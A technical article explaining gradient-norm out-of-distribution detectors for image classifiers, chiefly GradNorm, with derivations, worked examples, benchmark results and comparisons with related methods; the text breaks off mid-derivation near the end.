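# Parameter-gradient norm scores for out-of-distribution detection

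## Scoring unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from a machine-learning model's training distribution. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier with ten object classes will assign one of its ten labels to any picture, including a house number or a patch of woven fabric, and a detector should flag such pictures before anyone relies on the label. Researchers call the familiar inputs in-distribution (ID) and the others out-of-distribution (OOD). Parameter-gradient norm scores are a family of detectors that compute a loss for a single input to a trained network and measure how sensitive that loss is to each of the network's weights. They use the overall size of those sensitivities as evidence of how familiar the input is.

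The OOD images in these benchmarks belong to none of the classifier's classes, so an unusual image is not necessarily OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for any classifier with a dog class, because "dog" is still the correct label.

### Why a confident output is weak evidence

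An image classifier of the usual kind has a large part and a small part. The large part, the feature extractor, turns the pixels through many layers into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$. The small part is a single linear layer. For each of the $C$ classes it holds a weight vector $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$, from which it computes a raw class score, or logit:

$$z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

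$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

The largest $p_j$ does not reliably measure how well the network recognises the input, because the probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, with no entry for "none of these", and depend only on the gaps between logits. Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The top probability is 0.67, and it would be the same with logits of 12, 11 and 10. Now double the feature vector, with the biases at zero, so that the logits become 4, 2 and 0. The top probability rises to 0.87 because the feature vector has moved further from the boundary between the classes, even though the input is no more like the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the general reason why softmax confidence can be high for abnormal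 inputs.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The probability the classifier assigned to its top class averaged 91% on the noise.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In the same experiment, real digits mostly got even higher top probabilities than the noise images, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A detector can therefore use badly inflated probabilities as long as familiar inputs still score higher than unfamiliar ones.

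Post-hoc detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged and add only a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\gamma$. If higher scores indicate more familiar inputs, the detector accepts an input as ID when $S(x) \ge \gamma$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The usual threshold accepts about 95% of ID data, so setting it requires no OOD examples.

Two numbers recur in the literature as measures of how good a score is. Take an invented test with 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs, where higher scores mean more familiar:

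| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. There are 400 ID-OOD pairs here. The fifteen ID inputs at 9 each score higher than 19 OOD inputs, the four at 6 each score higher than 18, and the one at 3 scores higher than 12. The ID input therefore scores higher in 369 of the 400 pairs, an AUROC of 92.25%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and anything below 50% means the score ranks the two groups the wrong way round.

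FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so the same scores can give different values depending on which group is treated as positive. If ID is positive, the threshold must keep 19 of the 20 ID inputs, which puts it at 6. Two of the 20 OOD inputs also pass, so the FPR95 is 10%. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag every input scoring up to 7 to catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs. This also flags five of the 20 ID inputs, so the FPR95 is 25%.

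Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), which introduced the GradNorm score, treats ID as positive. So does the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, described in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In version 1.5, scores measure how foreign an input is, and OOD is the positive class. An FPR95 from the GradNorm paper and one from OpenOOD v1.5 are therefore different quantities, and subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel for their choice, although the image experiments in that paper take ID as positive and report one further measure both ways. AUROC is safer to compare across papers because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise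 comparison unchanged.

### The scores to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the oldest baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which uses the largest $p_j$ as the score. In a footnote, they mention also trying the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which measures how far the probabilities are from being all equal. Its results correlated highly with those of MSP, so the divergence by itself did not look like much of an improvement. GradNorm later used a KL divergence of this sort as its loss.

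The energy score puts back some of what the softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score an input by the log-sum-exp of its logits,

$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j},$$

which is the negative of what they call the energy, so that familiar inputs again score high. For the logits 2, 1, 0 it is 2.41 and for 12, 11, 10 it is 12.41, where MSP could not tell the two apart. In their own example, a network trained on the small object photographs of CIFAR-10 gave one of those photographs a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

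Their results also show why it helps to look at both metrics. On SVHN, a house-number dataset, the energy score had a lower FPR95 than MSP (35.59% versus 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% versus 91.89%). The energy score remains a standard component. *TriScore* (2026) builds on it, but first subtracts from each logit its average over ID data, because some classes get large logits whatever the input.

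Lee and colleagues work with features instead of outputs. Their Mahalanobis score measures how far the feature vector lies from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, in units that account for the spread $\Sigma$ of the features within classes:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Unlike MSP and energy, it needs a pass over the training data to estimate the averages and the spread. The full method also adds a small perturbation to the image and combines scores from several layers.

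The fourth baseline, ODIN, already uses a gradient, though of another kind; it comes up again below.

### The test sets

Researchers build a test by pairing the classifier's training dataset with public datasets that share none of its classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs.

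For ImageNet-1k, Huang and colleagues used four OOD sets. They took 10,000 images each from iNaturalist (plants and animals, in 110 classes that ImageNet lacks), SUN (scenes, 50 classes) and Places (scenes, 50 classes). They used only selected classes from SUN and Places because the full datasets overlap with ImageNet. The fourth set is Textures, which has 5,640 close-ups of surfaces in 47 categories.

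Zhang and colleagues divide their OOD sets into a hard group, near-OOD, and an easy group, far-OOD.

| Classifier trained on | OOD sets in the GradNorm paper | Near-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5 | Far-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, LSUN (crop), Places365, Textures | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same four | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
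| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR classifiers, near-OOD and far-OOD sets are divided by content. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both show single objects and draw on the same collection of tiny images, so differences in style give a detector little help. Images of digits, surfaces and scenery are far-OOD because they look clearly different. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide other sets this way, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD for ImageNet therefore means roughly "hard for current methods". The grouping has also changed over time. In 2022 Yang and colleagues counted Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet but not iNaturalist, which version 1.5 does count as far-OOD.

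None of the test sets in the GradNorm paper is in the near-OOD group for its classifier, and Zhang and colleagues remark that most of the older literature also tends to leave out near-OOD sets. SUN and Places, which make up half of the original ImageNet test, are not in the v1.5 ImageNet benchmark, so the average AUROCs from the two are computed over different images.

### Gradients with respect to weights and to pixels

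A loss is a number that grows as the network's output departs from some target. Training usually uses the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The parameter gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly.

Backpropagation computes the whole list for one input. The network first runs forwards and stores the activations at each layer. Then the chain rule runs backwards: from the loss to the logits, from the logits to the last layer's weights and to $h$, from $h$ to the layer below, and so on down. At the last layer the rule is short. The derivative for the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $j$ is

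$$h_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j},$$

and for the cross-entropy $\partial L/\partial z_j$ equals $p_j - 1$ for the target class and $p_j$ for every other class.

Suppose the feature vector is $h = (2, 1)$, the softmax output is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the target is the first class. The derivatives for the logits are $-0.3$, $0.2$ and $0.1$. Multiplying them by the first feature gives $-0.6$, $0.4$ and $0.2$, and by the second $-0.3$, $0.2$ and $0.1$. A norm reduces these six entries to a single number; the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, is 1.8. In training, an optimiser would average such gradients over many inputs and update the weights, whereas a detector only computes the norm and leaves the weights unchanged.

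Continuing the same backward pass to the pixels gives the input gradient, which describes the effect of a small change to the image while the weights stay fixed. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which uses this gradient. ODIN first divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, often 1,000. This moves all the probabilities close to $1/C$, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the benefit to the score again depending on differences between logits. Next, ODIN shifts every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that raises the top probability. This requires no label, because the target is the network's own prediction. ODIN then runs the altered image through the network and uses the top probability as the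 score. The shift tends to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

ODIN uses the gradient only to modify the input image, keeping its sign at each pixel and discarding its magnitude, and the score is still a softmax output. Huang and colleagues also draw this contrast between ODIN and gradient-norm scores. In their ImageNet experiments, they found that the pixel shift did not help and set it to zero, so the "ODIN" in that comparison is a temperature-scaled softmax score that uses no gradient.

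A parameter-gradient score uses the gradient's magnitude directly, but that magnitude depends on the label, and a test input, unlike a training example, comes without a correct one. In the small example above, changing the target from the first class to the third raises the L1 norm from 1.8 to 5.4, with the same network and the same image. A scoring method therefore has to specify which loss to backpropagate. The target can be the predicted class or a distribution over all the classes. GradNorm uses the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output. The method also has to specify which weights the norm covers. GradNorm uses only the last layer, which requires little computation, but the norm could also include the gradients of the layers below it.

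## The GradNorm score and its exact form at the last layer

GradNorm starts from the KL divergence between the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$, and the softmax output $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c \;-\; \log C$$

The first term is a cross-entropy whose target is $1/C$ for every class. The second is a constant, so it disappears on differentiation. The gradient of the loss is therefore the average of $C$ ordinary cross-entropy gradients, one for each label the input might have had, and no true label is needed. Huang and colleagues define the score as a norm of this gradient, by default the L1 norm over the weights $W$ of the last layer:

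$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial W} \right\|_1$$

A high score counts as evidence that the input is ID. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a classifier usually puts most of its probability on one class when the input is familiar. That output is far from uniform, so they expected the gradient towards uniformity to be large. The definition allows other norms and sets of weights, and they chose these defaults after comparing several. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still describes the score in the same form.

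As an algorithm, for one image:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature vector $h$ that enters the last layer.
2. Compute the logits, divide them by a temperature $T$ (1 by default) and apply the softmax.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between the softmax output and a target of $1/C$ for every class.
4. Backpropagate to the last layer's weights only, leaving out its biases.
5. Add up the absolute values of all the entries of that gradient. The sum is $S(x)$.
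6. Accept the image as ID if $S(x) \ge \gamma$.

The Python library `detectors` follows these steps closely. It extracts the features with gradient tracking off, then processes the images one at a time, because a single backward pass over a batch would add their gradients together. Its loss sums over the classes instead of averaging, which multiplies every score by $C$ but doesn't change the ranking of the inputs.

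### Derivation

With a temperature, the log-probability of class $c$ is $\log p_c = z_c/T - \log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$. Putting this into the loss gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k/T} \;-\; \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c=1}^{C} z_c \;-\; \log C.$$

At $T = 1$ the first term is the energy score, so the loss equals the energy score minus the average logit and a constant.

Differentiating with respect to one logit $z_j$, the first term contributes $p_j/T$ and the second $-1/(CT)$:

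$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

For the weight $W_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to class $j$, the last-layer rule multiplies this by $h_i$:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{1}{T}\, h_i \left(p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

This matrix is the outer product of the feature vector and the logit gradient. Every column is a multiple of $h$, which means the matrix has rank one (or is zero). The absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, and the double sum therefore splits:

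$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |h_i|\left|p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right| = \frac{1}{T}\underbrace{\left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)}_{U}\underbrace{\left(\sum_j \left|p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right|\right)}_{V}$$

The equality is exact for any network whose last layer is linear. If that layer has 2,000 features and 1,000 classes, the gradient has two million entries, but the 3,000 numbers in $h$ and $p$ determine all of them. A program can therefore compute the score from $h$ and $p$ without a backward pass.

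The factorisation appeared earlier, outside OOD detection. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows that, for a fully connected layer, the squared L2 norm of an example's weight gradient is the squared norm of the layer's input times the squared norm of the gradient at its output. Ordinary backpropagation already produces both the input and the output gradient. Goodfellow used this to compute the gradient norm of every example in a training batch, for uses such as sampling the examples with large gradients more often.

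Published formulas for the output factor differ by constants. Huang and colleagues define it as $\sum_j |1 - C p_j|$, which is $C$ times the $V$ used here, and divide by $C$ afterwards. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, use $V/2$, which they point out is the total variation distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of classes. They also note that a bias behaves like a weight on an extra feature fixed at 1. Including the bias gradients would therefore replace $U$ with $U + 1$.

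$V$ is 0 when the output is uniform. It reaches its maximum, $2(1 - 1/C)$, when one class has all the probability. That class contributes $1 - 1/C$, and the other $C-1$ classes contribute $1/C$ each. The maximum is 1.5 for four classes, 1.8 for ten and 1.998 for a thousand.

Because the differences $p_j - 1/C$ add up to zero, $V$ is also twice the sum of the positive differences. When only the top class exceeds $1/C$, $V = 2(p_{\max} - 1/C)$, and $V$ ranks such outputs exactly as MSP does. With many classes, the two can differ widely. If a classifier with 1,000 classes divides its probability evenly among ten dog breeds, MSP is only 0.1, but $V$ is 1.98, almost its maximum. $V$ is low only when the probability is spread over a large share of the classes, so splitting it among a few similar ones hardly lowers $V$.

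### Three worked inputs

Take a classifier with three features, four classes and $T = 1$. The numbers are invented.

| Input | $h$ | $p$ | $U$ | $V$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ID | (2, 0, 1) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| B, OOD | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C, OOD | (4, 3, 3) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

For input A the logit gradient is $(0.6, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$. Multiplying it by the first feature gives $1.2, -0.4, -0.4, -0.4$, whose absolute values add up to 2.4. The second feature is zero, so it adds nothing, and the third adds 1.2. The total is 3.6, which equals $3 \times 1.2$.

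A threshold of 2 correctly accepts A and rejects B. It also accepts C, as does every other threshold that accepts A. The classifier is less confident about C than about A, but C's features are more than three times as large.

The KL divergences are 0.90 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.43 for C, so using the loss as the score would have ranked all three correctly. The size of the gradient includes a factor $U$ that does not appear in the loss as a separate multiplier. This extra factor can help on real images. Huang and colleagues found that the gradient norm was clearly better than the divergence on ImageNet.

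### When the score must fail

The usual argument for GradNorm, that familiar inputs give peaked outputs, concerns only $V$ and doesn't explain why familiar inputs would have large features. According to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), cross-entropy training makes the correct logit large partly by making the feature vector large, and images unlike those in training tend to produce smaller feature vectors. This tendency has limits, because unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can also fool a network and activate its filters. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports behaviour in existing models that violates the basic assumptions of detectors based on feature norms, and suggests that such detectors may need special training schemes.

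An OOD input gets a higher score than an ID input whenever its advantage in $U$ outweighs its disadvantage in $V$:

$$\frac{U_{\mathrm{OOD}}}{U_{\mathrm{ID}}} > \frac{V_{\mathrm{ID}}}{V_{\mathrm{OOD}}}$$

With $U = 10$, as for input C, a top probability of 0.43 is enough to match A's score of 3.6 if the other three classes share the rest equally. If OOD inputs typically have larger features than ID inputs and about the same confidence, the ranking reverses and the AUROC drops below 50%. The detector can also wrongly reject an ID image. If the classifier is undecided among most of its classes, $V$ is near zero, and the detector rejects the image unless its features are enormous.

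Scaling up the features also raises the classifier's confidence when the biases are zero, so it increases the score in two ways. Doubling $h$ would raise input A's score from 3.6 to 8.9 without changing the direction of its features. The Mahalanobis distance can make the opposite error and accept OOD inputs when their features are small. *Mahalanobis++* artificially shrank the feature vectors of OOD images in a vision transformer, and at about half their original length the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of them as ID. With zero biases, shrinking the features always lowers the GradNorm score.

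A less obvious weakness is that $U$ depends on the scale of each feature. If we multiply the second feature of the classifier above by 10 for every input and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, every logit and prediction stays the same. Input A, whose second feature is zero, keeps its score of 3.6. Input B now has the feature vector $(1, 10, 0.5)$ and a score of 4.6, higher than A's. Two classifiers can therefore make the same predictions on every image and still produce different GradNorm rankings. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, adjusting the weights and biases in the layer below can produce this rescaling exactly. Training to predict labels does not directly determine the scale of each feature, although the optimiser and any penalty on large weights will favour some scales over others.

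Finally, the score uses only the feature vector's total size and ignores its direction, except where the direction affects the output. An unusual combination of features therefore gets the same score as a typical one with the same $U$ and $V$.

### Each factor on its own

Huang and colleagues tested $U$ and $V$ as separate scores on a ResNetv2-101 classifier (a 101-layer convolutional network) trained on ImageNet-1k. Each cell gives FPR95 (with ID as the positive class) and then AUROC, both in per cent.

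| OOD set | $U$ alone | $V$ alone | $U \times V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 77.84 / 74.33 | 66.14 / 88.45 | 50.03 / 90.33 |
| SUN | 61.90 / 78.74 | 69.49 / 83.13 | 46.48 / 89.03 |
| Places | 76.42 / 72.75 | 75.95 / 78.98 | 60.86 / 84.82 |
| Textures | 67.84 / 72.77 | 81.13 / 76.06 | 61.42 / 81.07 |
| Average | 71.00 / 74.65 | 73.18 / 81.66 | 54.70 / 86.31 |

The product beats both factors on every set. It accepts about 15 percentage points fewer OOD images as in-distribution than the better factor on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and about 6 fewer on Textures. The two factors evidently make different mistakes on this network. By AUROC, $V$ is the better single score on every set, but at the 95% threshold $U$ does better on SUN and Textures. The product still accepts more than half of the OOD images on average.

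On smaller problems the feature factor can do harm. Igoe and colleagues took networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10, and used each dataset in turn as ID with the other two as OOD. They also repeated the ImageNet test:

| ID set | OOD set | AUROC of $V$ | AUROC of GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 99.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.8 | 91.3 |
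| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.1 | 73.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-1k | average of four sets | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Multiplying by $U$ lowered the AUROC in five of the six small pairs. Two of those five are weak evidence about OOD detection, because MNIST and SVHN contain the same ten digits and differ only in how the digits look. Without those two, $V$ alone still had the higher AUROC in three of the remaining four pairs. Igoe and colleagues take the pattern to mean that the output is enough when the ID task is easy, whereas a harder task such as ImageNet needs the features as well. CIFAR-10 against SVHN does not fit this explanation well, because the feature factor helped a great deal there even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

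### The order of the norm

An $L_r$ norm raises the absolute values of the entries to the power $r$ before adding and takes the $r$-th root of the sum, so larger values of $r$ give more weight to the largest entries. In the limit, $L_\infty$ keeps only the largest. (Papers usually write $L_p$; here $p$ already stands for the softmax output.) Because the gradient has rank one, all of these norms factorise as well:

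$$S_r(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\|h\|_r \left\| p - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1} \right\|_r$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Changing $r$ therefore alters the feature factor and the output factor together. With $L_\infty$ the score becomes the largest feature times, in practically all cases, the top probability minus $1/C$, which is MSP shifted by a constant and multiplied by a single activation. For the three worked inputs, the L1 scores of 3.6, 1.0 and 9.0 become 1.55, 0.34 and 3.03 under L2, and 1.2, 0.15 and 1.8 under $L_\infty$. Input C still gets the highest score each time, but its lead over A shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5. Its activity is spread evenly over three features, and L1 rewards that more than the higher orders do.

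Huang and colleagues ran ten orders on the ImageNet classifier. These are the FPR95 values for six of them:

| Order $r$ | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60.30 | 48.53 | 64.10 | 53.21 | 56.54 |
| 0.5 | 65.28 | 51.98 | 67.39 | 41.54 | 56.55 |
| 0.8 | 66.25 | 54.52 | 69.01 | 33.40 | 55.80 |
| 1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
| 2 | 65.88 | 76.09 | 80.14 | 85.20 | 76.83 |
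| $\infty$ | 76.42 | 84.41 | 85.01 | 88.40 | 83.56 |

L1 clearly beats L2 and all higher-order norms. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 takes information equally from all dimensions of the gradient, while higher orders favour the large elements. Because the gradient factorises, favouring its large elements means favouring the strongest features and the top class. The experiment cannot show which of the two hurts detection. Igoe and colleagues noticed this limitation and varied the norm of $h$ while keeping the output factor fixed. They found that the choice of feature norm has a significant effect by itself.

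The results for orders below 1 are odd. The averages for 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 lie within two points of each other, but between 0.8 and 1 the error jumps from 33.40% to 61.42% on Textures and falls from 66.25% to 50.03% on iNaturalist. The score for any single input changes smoothly with $r$, so one would expect the rankings to change gradually too. A steep change over a short range is possible, but this one is hard to believe because the trend reverses on all four sets. From 0.3 to 0.8 the error rises on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, then drops at 1, while on Textures it falls steadily and then rises sharply. Huang and colleagues give no explanation. A difference between the L1 run and the fractional runs besides the order could produce such a break, but the published numbers are not enough to tell whether there was one. The case for L1 over the fractional orders rests on a margin of about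 one point in an average that combines changes in opposite directions.

### Temperature

The temperature $T$ enters the score through the factor $1/T$ and through the softmax inside $V$. The factor is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking, but the temperature in the softmax has a large effect on it.

As $T$ approaches zero, the gaps between the scaled logits grow without limit and the softmax puts all its probability on the top class. $V$ then has its maximum value, $2(1 - 1/C)$, for every input, so the ranking depends only on $U$. In the worked example, B's uncertain prediction would no longer affect its score, and the scores of A and B would differ only because their feature norms are 3 and 2.5.

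At high temperatures the scaled logits are all close to zero, where the exponential is nearly a straight line. Writing $\bar z$ for the average logit,

$$p_j \approx \frac{1}{C} + \frac{z_j - \bar z}{CT}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(x) \approx \frac{1}{T^2}\; U \cdot \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} |z_j - \bar z|.$$

The score then ranks inputs by $U$ times the mean absolute deviation of the logits, which is the average distance of the logits from their mean. Raising $T$ further scales all the scores by the same factor.

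The ImageNet results from Huang and colleagues follow both limits closely. The first four columns of numbers are FPR95 values:

| $T$ | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ alone | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| 0.0625 | 77.70 | 61.87 | 76.42 | 67.80 | 70.95 | 74.74 |
| 0.5 | 70.80 | 58.83 | 72.95 | 65.30 | 66.97 | 78.29 |
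| 1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |
| 2 | 58.06 | 41.03 | 55.71 | 65.94 | 55.19 | 86.13 |
| 4 | 71.69 | 47.37 | 61.96 | 71.21 | 63.06 | 81.62 |
| 64 | 80.53 | 56.53 | 70.08 | 75.09 | 70.56 | 76.95 |
| 1024 | 80.85 | 57.05 | 70.41 | 75.16 | 70.87 | 76.75 |

At $T = 0.0625$ the score is practically indistinguishable from $U$ alone, and between $T = 64$ and $T = 1024$ it barely changes. The low- and high-temperature scores are different detectors, and it is a coincidence that both have an average FPR95 of about 71%. The high-temperature one is better on SUN and Places and worse on iNaturalist and Textures.

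Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to $V$ going to zero, which makes the ID and OOD scores harder to tell apart. This cannot be the whole reason, because FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, and shrinking all of them by the same factor does not change the order. Raising the temperature can also change the order, because the output factor, which is bounded at $T = 1$ and rises less and less with extra confidence, becomes proportional to the logit deviation. The logit deviation has no upper bound, and if the biases are zero it doubles whenever $h$ doubles. The high-temperature score therefore grows with the square of the feature norm, which favours OOD inputs with large features even more. It would take a separate test to show whether this accounts for the losses on iNaturalist and Textures.

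ODIN's softmax score has a similar limit at high temperature, but in Liang and colleagues' experiments, a sufficiently high temperature improved detection. They expanded the score for large $T$ and found that it comes to depend almost entirely on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, after which raising the temperature has no further effect.

For GradNorm, $T = 1$ has the best average performance, and Huang and colleagues recommend it as a setting that needs no tuning. It beats $T = 2$ by only half a point of FPR95 and 0.2 points of AUROC on average, and $T = 2$ is better by about five points of FPR95 on both scene datasets. The main argument for $T = 1$ is that the classifier normally uses this temperature, so choosing it requires no OOD data.

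### Other methods called GradNorm

The name GradNorm was already in use before 2021. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, use it for "gradient normalization", a way of training one network on several tasks at once. The algorithm adjusts the size of each task's gradients during training to keep the tasks in balance. It has nothing to do with OOD detection.

Confusion about GradNorm within the field is harder to spot. The background appendix of *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes GradNorm as the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the input, with the loss taken at the predicted label and large values indicating OOD. It cites Huang and colleagues, but their score is the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the weights, with a uniform target and large values indicating in-distribution data.

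The same problem occurs in software. The GradNorm class in the Python library pytorch-ood implements a simplified version of an earlier method by Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib, according to the library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*. The class uses a vector of all ones as its target, sums squared L2 norms over all the network's parameters, and treats high values as OOD.

The same library implements the score from Huang and colleagues as GradNormKL, with the sign reversed so that OOD inputs score high. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* includes all parameters by default, so a user who wants the last-layer score has to select that layer. The code also differs from its documentation, which gives the logit gradient as $p_j - 1/C$. The code uses a binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class probability as a separate yes-or-no prediction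 and adds a penalty on $1 - p_j$. Before the sign change, and using only the last layer's weights, the code would give the three worked inputs scores of 6.8, 1.3 and 16.0 instead of 3.6, 1.0 and 9.0. The two sets of scores are not proportional, so GradNormKL can rank inputs differently from the published score.

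## How the choice of loss decides which inputs get large gradients

GradNorm treats a large gradient as a sign of a familiar input. A year earlier, *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) had proposed that unfamiliar inputs should produce the larger gradients. Both methods replace the missing label with a target that no training image has, and both teams reported that gradients separate ID from OOD images well. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from their loss functions, which have quite different gradients at the logits.

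### Why an unfamiliar input might need a larger update

Each training step moves the weights by the gradient times a learning rate, so the size of the gradient is proportional to how far the weights move. Lee and AlRegib reason from this that images like the training data should require only small changes to a fully trained network, while other images should require larger ones because the network lacks the features to represent them.

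Lee and AlRegib replace the missing label with a single artificial target, which they call a confounding label. Trying every class in turn would also work, but the computation would grow with the number of classes. A confounding label is a vector of $C$ zeros and ones with any number of ones except exactly one, which would make it an ordinary label. Their example is a dog-and-horse classifier given the target "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only has to connect them to the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the whole update should be larger.

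Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. It holds that most of a deep network is dedicated to extracting features and already does this well on ID data, so an input that requires a large change must be novel. They reject the hypothesis, partly because of a comparison between layers and partly because of what the gradient measures. Lowering the loss on one image doesn't require new features, because the network only has to change its output for that image, and its outputs for all other images can change too. The gradient is also just the slope of the loss at the current weights. Even when the slope is steep, a small change in the weights can be enough to fit the image well, so the slope alone doesn't determine how much the network would have to change in total.

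The reasoning behind GradNorm, that a peaked output is far from the uniform target, leaves out the features. Lee and AlRegib's argument can fail for the uniform target, even though no training image has the label "equal parts of every class", because softmax cross-entropy gradients for different labels can cancel when averaged. If four classes each have probability 0.25, the logit gradient for any single label has an L1 norm of 1.5, but the average over the four labels is exactly zero, so the gradient of every weight in the network is zero too. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023), which looks for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, nevertheless expects the average of the class gradients to be large on OOD data, where all classes are about equally unlikely.

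### The all-ones loss and the trained detector

For each image, Lee and AlRegib's method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the trained classifier and keep the $C$ logits.
2. Compute the binary cross-entropy between the logits and a vector of all ones.
3. Backpropagate this loss to every weight and bias in the network.
4. For each parameter set, meaning the weights or the biases of one layer, compute the squared L2 norm of its gradient.
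5. Concatenate these norms into one vector and feed it to a small detector network, which classifies the image as familiar or unfamiliar.

For a target $y$ with entries 0 or 1, the binary cross-entropy is

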